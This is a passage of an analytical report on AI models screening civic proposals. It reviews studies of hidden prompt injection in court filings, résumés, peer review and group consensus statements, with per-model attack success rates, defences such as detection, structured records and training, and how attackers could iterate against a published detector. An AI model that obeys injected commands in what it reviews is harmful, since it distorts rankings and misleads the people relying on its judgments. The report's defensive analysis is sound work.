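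People have also tried prompt injection in court filings. On 24 July 2026 a man representing himself in Connecticut's Superior Court filed a motion containing hidden instructions for any AI model to agree with it. The judge found the text and ordered him to explain why he should not face sanctions. He then hid more text in later filings, mostly jokes. According to Techdirt, he claimed he had been auditing the court's AI systems to find out whether anyone read his filings. Nothing in Techdirt's account suggests that the court was using a model to read the motion, so this case, too, is evidence only of an attempt. Earlier in the year, lawyers were fined for trying prompt injection in a Brazilian labour court.

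These cases were found because someone happened to look. The best evidence of how common hidden text is comes from hiring. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their software flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, for hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening.

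Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden keywords, such as extra skills or invented experience, rather than commands. Zhang and colleagues call this a form of prompt injection, but it is closer to what submitters already do openly when they write for the model. The percentages for their two sets of résumés imply that only about 140, or 0.07% of the total, contained explicit instructions. At that rate, a city with 1,000 proposals would expect fewer than one to contain them.

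The timing also suggests that many applicants were targeting older software. From 2019 to 2023, before screening with language models was common, hidden text appeared in 0.6 to 0.8% of the résumés in one of the sets. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

The overall figure of 1% could be too high or too low. When people checked a sample of the flagged résumés, about 14% were false alarms, which lowers the estimate to roughly 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues still call 1% a conservative lower bound, because their software may miss some cases. They found no hidden text in a sample of 100 résumés that the software had passed. But with a sample that small, as many as 3% of all the passed résumés could still contain hidden text, which would make the true figure several times higher.

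A city might receive more commands than an employer does, or fewer. Job applicants send the same résumé to many employers and can't be sure a language model will read it. If a city announces that a model will screen proposals, submitters know it will read any command they include. But a city can also publish the proposals it receives, and few people would want their neighbours to find a command in theirs.

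### What happened when model reviewers read hidden text

The most direct experiments come from peer review. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of one urology paper, three with deliberate flaws, and collected many model reviews of each version with and without hidden text. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) used 180 medical papers but collected only one review from each model under each condition. The largest and most recent test is the benchmark *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, May 2026).

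| Study | Models | Papers | Effect of hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini | Four versions of one paper, 30 reviews per condition | Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tomazini and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Opus 4 | 180 medical papers | 84% of recommendations reversed |
| Li and colleagues | 12 models released from July 2024 to May 2026 | 898 machine learning papers | Between 0% and 94% of low-scoring papers rose to 8 or more out of 10 |

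Choi and colleagues repeated each condition 30 times, so chance is very unlikely to explain such a large jump. But they started from a single paper, and all three models were old by the time the study came out. The hidden text also made the models worse at finding the deliberate flaws. The share of reviews that found every flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%.

In July and August 2025, Tomazini and colleagues tested whether hidden text could reverse a model's recommendation to accept or reject a paper. The text always asked for the opposite of the model's first recommendation. They then repeated the tests with a prompt that told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. Across all 720 cases, this warning reduced the share of reversals only from 84% to 77%, and they conclude that it made no meaningful difference.

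Adding up their results by direction gives a more mixed picture:

| Hidden text asked for | First recommendations it could reverse | Reversed without a warning | Reversed with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 77 | 58 (75%) | 31 (40%) |
| Rejection | 643 | 550 (86%) | 522 (81%) |

Submitters normally want acceptance, and the warning almost halved the number of reversals in that direction. But there were only 77 such cases, and a 40% reversal rate is still far too high for a filter. Some of the reversals towards rejection might not have come from following the hidden instructions. With the warning, Claude Opus 4 detected the hidden text in nearly 99% of manuscripts, then reversed only 3 of 32 recommendations when the text asked for acceptance, but 67 of 148 when it asked for rejection. It may have marked papers down for containing hidden text, whatever the text asked for. DeepSeek-V3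 detected the text in 61% of manuscripts and changed its recommendation in all but one case, so detecting a command doesn't guarantee that a model will disregard it.

Asking for a stricter review gave no better results. When Choi and colleagues told the models to be critical, two of the three still recommended acceptance every time they read the hidden text. The third, GPT-4o mini, almost never recommended acceptance, but it gave every manuscript higher scores and asked for only minor revisions.

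Li and colleagues used one short hidden instruction asking for a positive review, with papers from three machine learning conferences. They looked only at papers to which the model had first given less than 8 out of 10. These are some of the results for the oldest and newest of the three conferences:

| Model | NeurIPS 2022: first score below 8 | Of these, raised to 8 or more | ICLR 2025: first score below 8 | Of these, raised to 8 or more |
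|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 94% | 60% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 13% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48% | 63% | 14% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 44% | 11% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 8% | 91% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | over 99% | 0% | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | under 1% | 96% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | over 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, and neither size nor age is a good guide. GPT-5.4-mini resisted the attack as well as the full GPT-5.4. The attack worked about as often on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, as on Gemini 3 Flash. None of the 12 models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so an operator would need to test the model it plans to use.

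The last four models in the table may look safer than they are, because they also scored papers most harshly. The table would not show a command that raised a paper's score from 3 to 5, though such an increase could move a proposal a long way up a ranking. When any increase is counted, the attack raised the scores of 7 to 22% of low-scoring papers for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since Li and colleagues did not compare the attack with a harmless extra sentence.

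### Why the same trick can look harmless or decisive

Model reviewers are often lenient, so an experiment can find that a hidden request for praise makes no difference simply because the paper would have received the top score without it.

Llama 3.3 70B is an extreme case in the benchmark because it gave 8 or more to 290 of the 298 ICLR 2025 papers before any attack. The hidden instruction raised three of the remaining eight scores. An analysis of all 298 papers would show that the attack changed only 1% of scores, which would make it look harmless. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at papers whose scores had room to rise. At NeurIPS 2022, the same model scored 20 papers below 8, and the instruction raised all 20 scores.

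The medical experiments avoided this problem in other ways. None of the models in the study by Choi and colleagues recommended acceptance without hidden text, so every recommendation could improve. When a model had already accepted a paper, Tomazini and colleagues made the attack ask for rejection instead. If they had asked only for acceptance, DeepSeek-V3 could have changed at most three of its 180 recommendations, because it had already accepted the other 177, and a model that changed its recommendation every time would have seemed almost immune.

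If a lenient model filters proposals with a low cut-off, an attack can achieve only a limited amount because almost every proposal passes anyway. An attack matters more in a ranking. If 500 of 1,000 proposals tie at 8, a command that gets its proposal a 10 moves it to the top of the list, while one that gets it an 8 only adds it to the tie.

Suppose that honest proposals rarely get top marks and that ten of the 1,000 contain a command. If the command works 65% of the time, as it did with Gemini 3 Flash on the NeurIPS papers, six or seven of those ten would probably get onto a ballot of 20. If it works less than 1% of the time, as with GPT-5.4, most likely none would. The 1% of submissions that contain a command can therefore fill a third of the ballot, because it has room for only 2% of all submissions.

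The main benchmark used one instruction in one place, but a determined submitter with access to the same model could try many variations and succeed more often. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, Li and colleagues moved the instruction to a different place in the paper, and the share of low-scoring papers that reached 8 rose from 71% to 87%. Changing the wording had a larger effect, while repeating the instruction made no consistent difference.

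### One opinion among five

A hidden command in peer review usually benefits one paper, but when a model writes a single statement for a whole group, one member's command can change what everyone appears to think. Gudiño-Rosero and three co-authors tested this using opinions that British participants had written for the Habermas Machine experiments in 2023.

They chose yes-or-no questions, such as whether Scotland should leave the UK, each with three to six written opinions. For 62 of these questions, they replaced one opinion with a text that tried to dictate the group's statement. Some of these attacks gave a direct order or insisted that the group could never agree, while others used emotional language, invented experts or false statistics. Some argued for the policy and others against it. Unlike the text hidden in manuscripts, these attacks were ordinary readable opinions that anyone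 in the group could have recognised.

Seven models then wrote consensus statements with and without the attacks. The models were LLaMA 3.1 8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma E4B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano. A small classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. The researchers kept only cases where the statement written without an attack matched the group's majority view, which left about 35,500 pairs of statements.

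Their main measure is the misalignment rate:

misalignment rate = pairs in which the attack changed the statement's position / all pairs

If an attack turns 30 of 100 statements from "disagree" to "agree" and another 10 from "agree" to "ambiguous", the rate is 40%. The measure includes changes that the attacker didn't want, so it shows how much an attack disturbs the result, which can be more than the attacker controls. These are the changes in the direction the attack asked for:

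| Statement without the attack | Attack in favour: became agreement | Attack against: became disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| On the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Statements counted as ambiguous if opinions were evenly balanced, for example two in favour and two against, or if most people were unsure. These were the easiest to change, which makes sense because a single honest opinion can also tip an evenly balanced group. The 58% is arguably more worrying, because one command turned a majority against a policy into a majority for it more often than not, which one more supporter should rarely do.

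The most effective attacks were direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible. Emotional appeals, invented experts and false statistics worked less well. The models confused what participants had written with instructions about the task, and Gudiño-Rosero concludes that persuasion is not the main weakness. A filter that looks for manipulative language probably won't fix that confusion.

The researchers also compared each question with the parties' 2024 manifestos to see which parties would gain from a change in the statement. With nearly all the models, attacks that helped right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, succeeded more often than those that helped left-wing pro-independence parties, such as the Scottish National Party and Sinn Féin. Neither group included Labour or the Liberal Democrats.

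The right could gain more even if the models had no political leaning. Attacks in favour of a policy worked better than attacks against one, so a party that supported more of the policies in the questions would gain more. Either way, an operator can't assume that prompt injection helps all sides equally, even if all sides try it equally often.

All seven models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor or cheap to use online. The original experiment used a larger model, with 70 billion parameters. Larger or newer models might resist better, as some did in the peer-review benchmark, but Gemini's results suggest that this isn't guaranteed. The test also left out the stage where participants ranked and criticised the statements, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

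### Reading only what people can see

The simplest defence against hidden text is to give the model only what a person would see. An operator can turn each page into an image for the model to read, or accept proposals only as plain text in a web form. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for text that software extracts from the file but that doesn't appear on the visible page. They did this in two ways, and hireEZ now uses both.

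The first method uses simple rules to find text that people can't see, then has GPT-5 judge only the suspicious passages. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé. The second gives GPT-5 the page images and all the extracted text, and costs 1.3 cents per résumé. Checking 1,000 proposals of similar length would cost about ten cents with the first and $13 with the second, so a city could afford either.

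People checked 100 résumés that both methods had flagged, and all of them contained deliberately hidden text. Of the résumés that only one method flagged, 40 to 52% were false alarms, often caused by decorative text or watermarks. A city should therefore have someone look at a flagged file before rejecting the proposal.

This defence removes hidden keywords and hidden commands, but not visible ones. The attacks on consensus statements would have passed all of these checks. Making a command visible helps only if a person reads the proposal, and the city is using a model because there are too many proposals for people to read.

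### Detecting commands and deleting them

A second model can read each submission first and flag those that contain commands. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, and all three did badly. PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged the great majority of the honest résumés. PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for explicit orders, which most of the hidden text didn't contain. A short passage is also easy to miss in a long résumé.

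Detection worked much better on short opinions that contained real commands. Gudiño-Rosero used GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an OpenAI model for classifying text, which flagged 99.3% of the attacks and none of the genuine opinions. The software replaced each flagged text with a note that an opinion had been deleted.

The researchers then added two more layers and measured the misalignment rate after each. They tested this only on LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of their small models:

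| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detection | 47.7% |
| Detection and structured records | 41.6% |
| Detection, structured records and training | 20.2% |

Removing over 99% of the attacks lowered the rate by only about ten percentage points, probably because LLaMA 3.1 8B is bad at working out what the majority thinks. The researchers note that such models struggle with the counting involved. Even after the command is gone, the model has to read the remaining opinions, see which side has more support and write a statement that reflects it, and it still got this wrong almost half the time.

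Much of the 57.9% probably comes from the model's unreliability, which a test without attacks would also have exposed, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers succeeded. The attacks clearly had an effect, since most ambiguous statements moved towards agreement when attackers asked for it. But an operator who saw only the final fall to 20.2% might overestimate how well the defences stopped attackers, because a large part of the improvement came from better counting.

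### Replacing submissions with structured records

The next layer keeps the original wording away from the model that writes the statement. A classifier labels each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and a separate model, GPT-4.1 Nano, lists the person's reasons as bullet points. The model that writes the statement receives only these labels and bullet points, so a command in the original text would have to survive this rewriting to reach it. This layer reduced the misalignment rate from 47.7% to 41.6%.

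The city's intake step could do something similar by reducing each proposal to a category, a place, a cost and a short list of reasons. But the model that fills in this record still reads the original text, so a command in that text could influence what it writes. Rewriting also loses detail, such as the armrests in the bench proposal. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that the summaries can flatten people's language, invent reasons or slightly reframe an opinion.

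False information can also get through such a record more easily than a command can. *ResumeShield* notes that invented qualifications can work better than instructions in hiring, because many systems sort a résumé into fixed fields before scoring it. An instruction doesn't fit in a field for "years of experience", but a false number does. A city's record of estimated costs would likewise keep out a command to approve the playground, but a submitter could still give half the real cost.

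*ResumeShield* also cites experiments in which self-promoting text improved an applicant's rank when the applicants were about equally good and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many did. Proposals near the cutoff for a ballot are often about equally good, so a few false claims could matter most there.

### Training the model to count first

The largest improvement came from training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model produce rewarded outputs more often. They rewarded LLaMA 3.1 8B for listing each participant's position, then working out the majority, and only then writing the statement. They trained it on 239 questions and tested it on the other 62, where the misalignment rate fell from 41.6% to 20.2%.

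Other methods did less well. Training the model to prefer valid statements over ones that followed an attack, and two recent security techniques, left the rate at 46 to 47%. Giving a model a calculator for the count, without further training, lowered it to 29.6%, which again suggests that unreliable counting was a large part of the problem.

Many of the remaining errors don't look like obedience to the attacker either. With all the defences in place, 27 to 29% of statements that should have expressed disagreement became ambiguous. When attacks argued against a policy, 21.1% of the ambiguous statements moved towards agreement, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

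The defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack, which matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000 groups each write a statement and attackers target ten of them. The defences reduce the number of attacked statements that change position from about six to two, but they also change the position of about 149 of the other 990. If every change is equally harmful, the full set of defences is worthwhile only when attackers target more than about 28% of the groups.

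Changes are not all equally harmful, because an attacker pushes the result in a chosen direction, while the side effects may partly cancel out and some may even correct the original model's mistakes. But an operator that expects few attacks might do better with detection alone, since it deleted no genuine opinions in this test.

### Attackers who learn the defence

All these figures come from a fixed collection of 40 attack texts, written in ordinary language by researchers who were not trying to get around the defences. A real submitter can change the text until it works. Gudiño-Rosero argues that anyone can study a published detector and write an attack it misses, however accurate it is on today's attacks. The thesis doesn't test this, but a simple calculation shows why it is a serious concern.

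Suppose a detector catches 99.3% of attacks and the submitter has a copy of it. If each new version of an attack has an independent 0.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 versions gets through is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. The submitter can test all 100 versions privately and send the city only one that passed, so the first attack the city receives gets past its detector. Versions of the same attack are not independent, so the true chance could be lower, but a skilled submitter would also learn from each failure, which could raise it.

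The thesis also didn't test attacks written as strings of code-like text, which detectors may miss because they look nothing like a normal order. Attackers could also write opinions that still influence the result after they are converted into structured records. And because the researchers checked only the final statements, they can't be sure that the trained model applies the majority rule rather than a shortcut that usually gives the same answer.

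Gudiño-Rosero suggests that the model which writes the structured records could be one that the public can't access, so that attackers can't practise on it. But residents and independent researchers couldn't test that model either, and would have to take the operator's word that it treats honest proposals fairly.

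## Who controls the gatekeeper: operators, suppliers and shared models

An operator can change the ballot before the model reads a single proposal, for instance by giving one criterion more weight than another.

Suppose a city's model scores every proposal from 1 to 10 for need and for feasibility. The benches get 9 and 5, and the playground gets 6 and 8. With equal weights, both average 7. If need counts for 60%, the benches win by 7.4 to 6.8. If feasibility counts for 60%, the playground wins by 7.2 to 6.6. Both weightings are easy to defend, but voters don't see them.

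An operator who favours one proposal can also try several reasonable prompts and keep the one whose result it likes. If each prompt has an independent 20% chance of putting that proposal on the ballot, the chance that at least one of ten prompts will is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The chosen prompt may look fair to anyone who reads it, so an outsider could detect this only with a log of the discarded runs.

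### Four ways to read 63 documents

An operator might hope that testing would reveal the right method. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, of Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, compared four ways of finding the themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI from 2017 to 2024. In each, the basic step was to find what the documents had in common, usually by labelling passages with short codes and grouping the codes into themes. These are the results, from *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026):

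| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading, including assumptions the texts leave unstated |
| A statistical model that finds words occurring together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
| A custom version of GPT-4 following a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine |

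All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in speed, cost, depth and human control. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them, so a department has to decide how much depth to give up for speed.

The script's final themes depended heavily on people, although it looks the most automatic. It treated each document separately, so many of its 57 themes overlapped. The researchers wrote criteria for merging them and checked the remaining themes against the quotations. In their view, whoever writes such criteria decides which themes exist. In the imaginary city, that person decides whether benches with armrests remain a separate proposal.

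The study used one set of documents and a GPT-4 model from 2024, which sometimes followed instructions inconsistently. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but people would still have to decide who should write the criteria.

### How much a reworded prompt changes

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) cites four studies in which changes to a prompt's format, order or instructions altered models' outputs. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that superficial changes to the prompt, such as dropping a request for a one-sentence description, made little difference when GPT-4o scored forecasters' explanations.

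In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models ranked solutions to maths problems using prompts with different scoring scales. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.961 and 0.954. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) suggests that much of the earlier concern about prompt sensitivity was due to crude marking software. When this software marked the answers of four models, the correlation between the models' rankings under different prompts was 0.31. It rose to 0.92 when another language model marked the answers, apparently because the software had failed to recognise correct answers in unexpected forms.

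A reworded prompt can change a ballot even if its rankings have a 0.95 correlation with the original prompt's. If 1,000 proposals have normally distributed scores, two such prompts would share only about 14 of their top 20. The maths study also averaged 64 scores for each solution, which removes most of the random variation, and maths problems have right answers. A city that scores each proposal once will probably get less stable results. Some rewordings, such as Zhu and colleagues' instruction to be extremely critical, are meant to change the scores.

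Averaging a model's scores over several runs or wordings can recover a ranking, but the operator still won't know where to put the cut-off. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gives an example in which experts rate four articles 4, 3, 2 and 1, while a model nearly always answers 3. Over five runs, the model's averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The order is right, but a cut-off of 3 passes two articles and a cut-off of 2.5 passes all four, including the one the experts rated worst.

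### What the supplier controls

The operator usually gets its model from a supplier, which decides how to train it and when to replace it. If the supplier replaces the model between two funding rounds, the same prompt may produce a different ballot.

Turobov and Coyle sent documents to a company's model in both of their GPT methods. An institution whose data rules forbid this could not use either one, and they were the only two methods that worked at scale and provided quotations. The researchers also could not control the model's settings through the chat interface. They see commercial services as a step towards models that public bodies run themselves, which would cost more but give the responsible authority more control.

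Gudiño-Rosero argues that the freedom to switch suppliers reduces the risk of manipulation, but notes that no way of funding a model removes that risk. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, Llama depends on a private company's researchers, Mistral on venture capital, and Falcon on the government of Abu Dhabi. Switching helps less when the alternatives share a fault, as with the 18 models that all neglected unusual opinions to about the same degree.

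### Power without intention

Around 1960, political scientists such as Robert Dahl studied power by looking at who got their way in important decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up for decision. When they fully succeed, researchers have no decision on that issue to study.

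In his research on New Haven, Dahl found that a citizens' commission had never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and he took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. A city that judges its model's influence by counting rejections could make the same mistake as Dahl. If residents learn that the model rejects ideas without a cost estimate, they may stop sending such ideas, and the rejection rate will fall even though the model has more influence than before.

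It is less clear whether the argument fits a gatekeeper with no aims. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) set three conditions for a power relationship: two parties want different things, one gives way to the other, and it does so for fear of losing something it values more than what it gives up. When a model misreads a resident's proposal, the resident has not given way to anyone, and nobody has made a threat. Bachrach and Baratz call it "force" when someone gets their way without the other's compliance, but nobody gets their way through a simple misreading.

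Their 1962 article makes more allowance for unintended domination. A footnote describes a subtler form, in which the people who dominate are not conscious of it because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. An operator who installs a standard prompt and never checks what it removes could fit this description.

In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Debnam criticised Bachrach and Baratz's theory for not separating covert control from a general "mobilization of bias", the tendency of established arrangements to favour some interests over others. An operator who words a filter to exclude rent control is exercising covert control, while a filter that happens to favour polished English has a bias that nobody planned. In their reply, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz located power mainly in those who shape or reinforce norms, institutions and procedures, rather than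 in those who decide agendas.

The theory therefore fits operators and suppliers better than it fits the model. An unintended effect can also become a use of power, for example when an operator learns that its filter removes mostly tenants' proposals and chooses not to change it.

### Predicting how people will vote

To steer a vote, an operator also needs to know what voters want. Romer and Rosenthal's setter, for instance, must know the median voter's ideal budget to find the largest one that will pass. Gudiño-Rosero used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election to test whether language models could supply such knowledge.

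The data came from 267 volunteers who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six models on data from half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political leaning. Llama 2 7B did best, predicting 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B got about 70%.

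A simpler method is to assume that left-wing voters always pick Lula's policies and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted 65 to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

An agenda setter cares more about the total than about any one voter. The researchers measured each policy's popularity by its win rate:

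win rate = times people chose the policy / times it appeared in a pair.

The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in win rates across the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. The group was small and leaned left, so the results don't show how well the models would predict Brazilians in general. All six models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

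Totals are easier to predict than individual votes because random errors partly cancel. Suppose 60% of 1,000 voters support a proposal and a model predicts each vote correctly 77% of the time. Its predictions would include about 554 votes in favour, fewer than the actual 600 but still a majority. If support is 52%, the model still predicts the right outcome a little under 80% of the time.

Systematic errors don't cancel out across voters. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than others. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of a proposal's supporters but only 70% of its opponents. If 45% of voters support the proposal, the model predicts 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 52.5% in favour, so it wrongly predicts that the proposal will pass. An operator who wants to steer the vote may still find such predictions useful, because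 imperfect predictions are better than guessing. A city that removed proposals because of them would silence the people whom the model predicts least accurately.

### When many gatekeepers make the same mistake

The Brazilian study also tested a majority vote among its models, which did no better than the single models. Combining judgments helps most when their mistakes differ, and language models seem to make many of the same mistakes.

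This matters to anyone who takes a rejected proposal elsewhere. Suppose five funders each accept a quarter of the proposals they receive:

| | Five independent gates | Five identical gates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing at least one | 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% | 25% |
| Of 100 proposals, accepted somewhere | 76 | 25 |
| Of 100 proposals, accepted nowhere | 24 | 75 |

If all five funders use the same model and prompt and get the same verdict each time, their gates are identical. Real funders fall somewhere between identical and independent gates. Some agreement is desirable, since a good proposal should have a better chance everywhere. The danger is that several funders will make the same mistake about a good proposal.

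*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Gatekeepers may therefore become less diverse as models improve.

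They also simulated hiring, with up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain all of these rejections.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models from ten suppliers choose between pairs of invented job applicants, both before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills fitted the job, but it also made their decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%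 across demographic groups, mainly because of a bias against older applicants.

Kim and colleagues cite an argument that shared hiring models can benefit applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose the best. This is less persuasive for proposals. A town needs to build its benches only once, so further acceptances help the submitter little, while a rival idea that the shared model rejected has lost its only chance.

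The calculation above doesn't apply to a resident who can submit an idea only to one city's ballot, because that ballot has a single gate. But shared errors also weaken a pipeline in which a second model checks the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given.

### When agents cast the votes

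Shared errors could spread to the vote if people let agents vote for them. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent with GPT-4o mini and tested it on 3,383 past proposals from eight token-holder organisations. The agent used the text of each proposal, forum comments, similar past proposals, market data and the progress of the vote. They built it because often fewer than 10% of eligible members vote.

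The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average regular voter. But most votes were lopsided, with an average of 94% of voting power behind the winner. On 156 contested proposals, where the winner had at most 60%, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. An agent that couldn't see how the vote was going still matched 91.7% of results, so having that information made little difference overall.

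Matching the result is also a poor measure of how well an agent represents someone. A member who opposes a popular proposal wants an agent that votes against it, but that vote would count as an error in this test. The agent's prompt was to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and a member with a different priority would need a different prompt.

Suppose 40 of 100 members use one such agent with one standard prompt, so whoever writes the prompt in effect casts 40 votes. The option the agent picks then needs only 11 of the other 60 votes for a majority, and it wins 70 to 30 if those 60 split evenly.

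The loss of independence can also make a group less reliable. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are more likely to be right than wrong and err independently, a majority is more reliable than one voter. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one agent that is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time.

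Agents that know their users well would vote more independently than this. But if they run on the same model as the gatekeeper, they may share its mistakes and fail to correct them. An operator with access to the same agents could also test a proposal on them before the vote instead of guessing whether it will pass.

### The dispute over delegation

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions. They say the losing side needs a reason to accept the result, and a majority vote provides one because anyone can understand how it produced its winner. Nobody can fully inspect how a model arrived at a consensus statement, and running it again may produce a different one. They also value participation for its own sake. People sometimes change their minds when they meet opponents, and an agent that extrapolates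 from their old opinions takes away that chance.

They doubt that politics suffers from a shortage of proposals, and suspect that some AI-written statements win approval by being vague. But they think models could help governments draw on public comments if tests of accuracy improve, and they see more promise in informal uses, such as helping people find and translate information.

Their point about acceptance applies strongly to a filter. A resident whose proposal loses a vote knows that other people didn't want it, but a resident knows much less when a model removes the proposal. But a majority vote doesn't work for 1,000 proposals that nobody has time to read, and the usual alternative is a committee whose reasoning may be just as hard to inspect.

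Advocates of AI-assisted democracy start from this shortage of time. Gudiño-Rosero points out that elections force people to choose between bundles of policies. Personal agents could let them express a view on each policy without studying them all. Other projects leave more of the work to people. In Recursive Public, which Lazar and Manuali describe, participants set priorities for AI policy by voting on one another's short statements, and a language model summarised the discussion. In Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 wrote the statements, and 84% of participants said the one assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali reply that people would be harder to please if more were at stake.

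The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research for the European Union, sets much stricter rules in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (March 2026). Reviewers may not delegate understanding or assessing a proposal to AI. They may not read an AI summary instead of the proposal, have AI draft a review for them to edit, or ask AI whether their own review misses an important point. These bans still apply when reviewers run the model on their own computers to protect confidentiality. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or look up information on the topic.

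The ban on checking for missing points is debatable, because such a check could catch a mistake and the reviewer would still make the decision. The ERC answers that deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's job. The rules suit experts who have agreed to read each proposal in full. A city can't ask the same of residents, and if it applied the ERC's principle to them, nobody could vote after reading only an AI summary.

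The public seems to prefer an AI that helps people decide to one that decides for them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about how they would like their communities to make decisions. An AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide was the choice of 49.7%, while 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them and 3.7% wanted an AI to do so. Only 13.5% would base new policy on common ground that an AI had identified. The sample came from an online recruitment service and 67% of respondents were under 35, so it doesn't represent the world's population.

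Real elections offer a little more evidence. Gudiño-Rosero writes that a candidate who promised an "AI mayor" for Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, got 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

The Collective Intelligence Project reports no survey results about AI that chooses what people get to vote on. A voter who gets an AI's explanation of 20 proposals may feel that AI only helped, even if another model had already removed 980 others.

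## Safeguards: keeping the agenda representative and open to challenge

The most obvious safeguard is for a person to approve the final agenda. Suppose a model reduces 200 proposals to a ballot of 20. A city employee can read all 20 in an afternoon and remove any that are illegal or make no sense. But the employee never sees the other 180, so they can't bring back a good proposal that the model rejected.

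The city could instead have someone confirm every rejection, as many employers say they do when hiring. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. This helps only if the reviewers are willing to overrule the model.

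### How often people overrule a model

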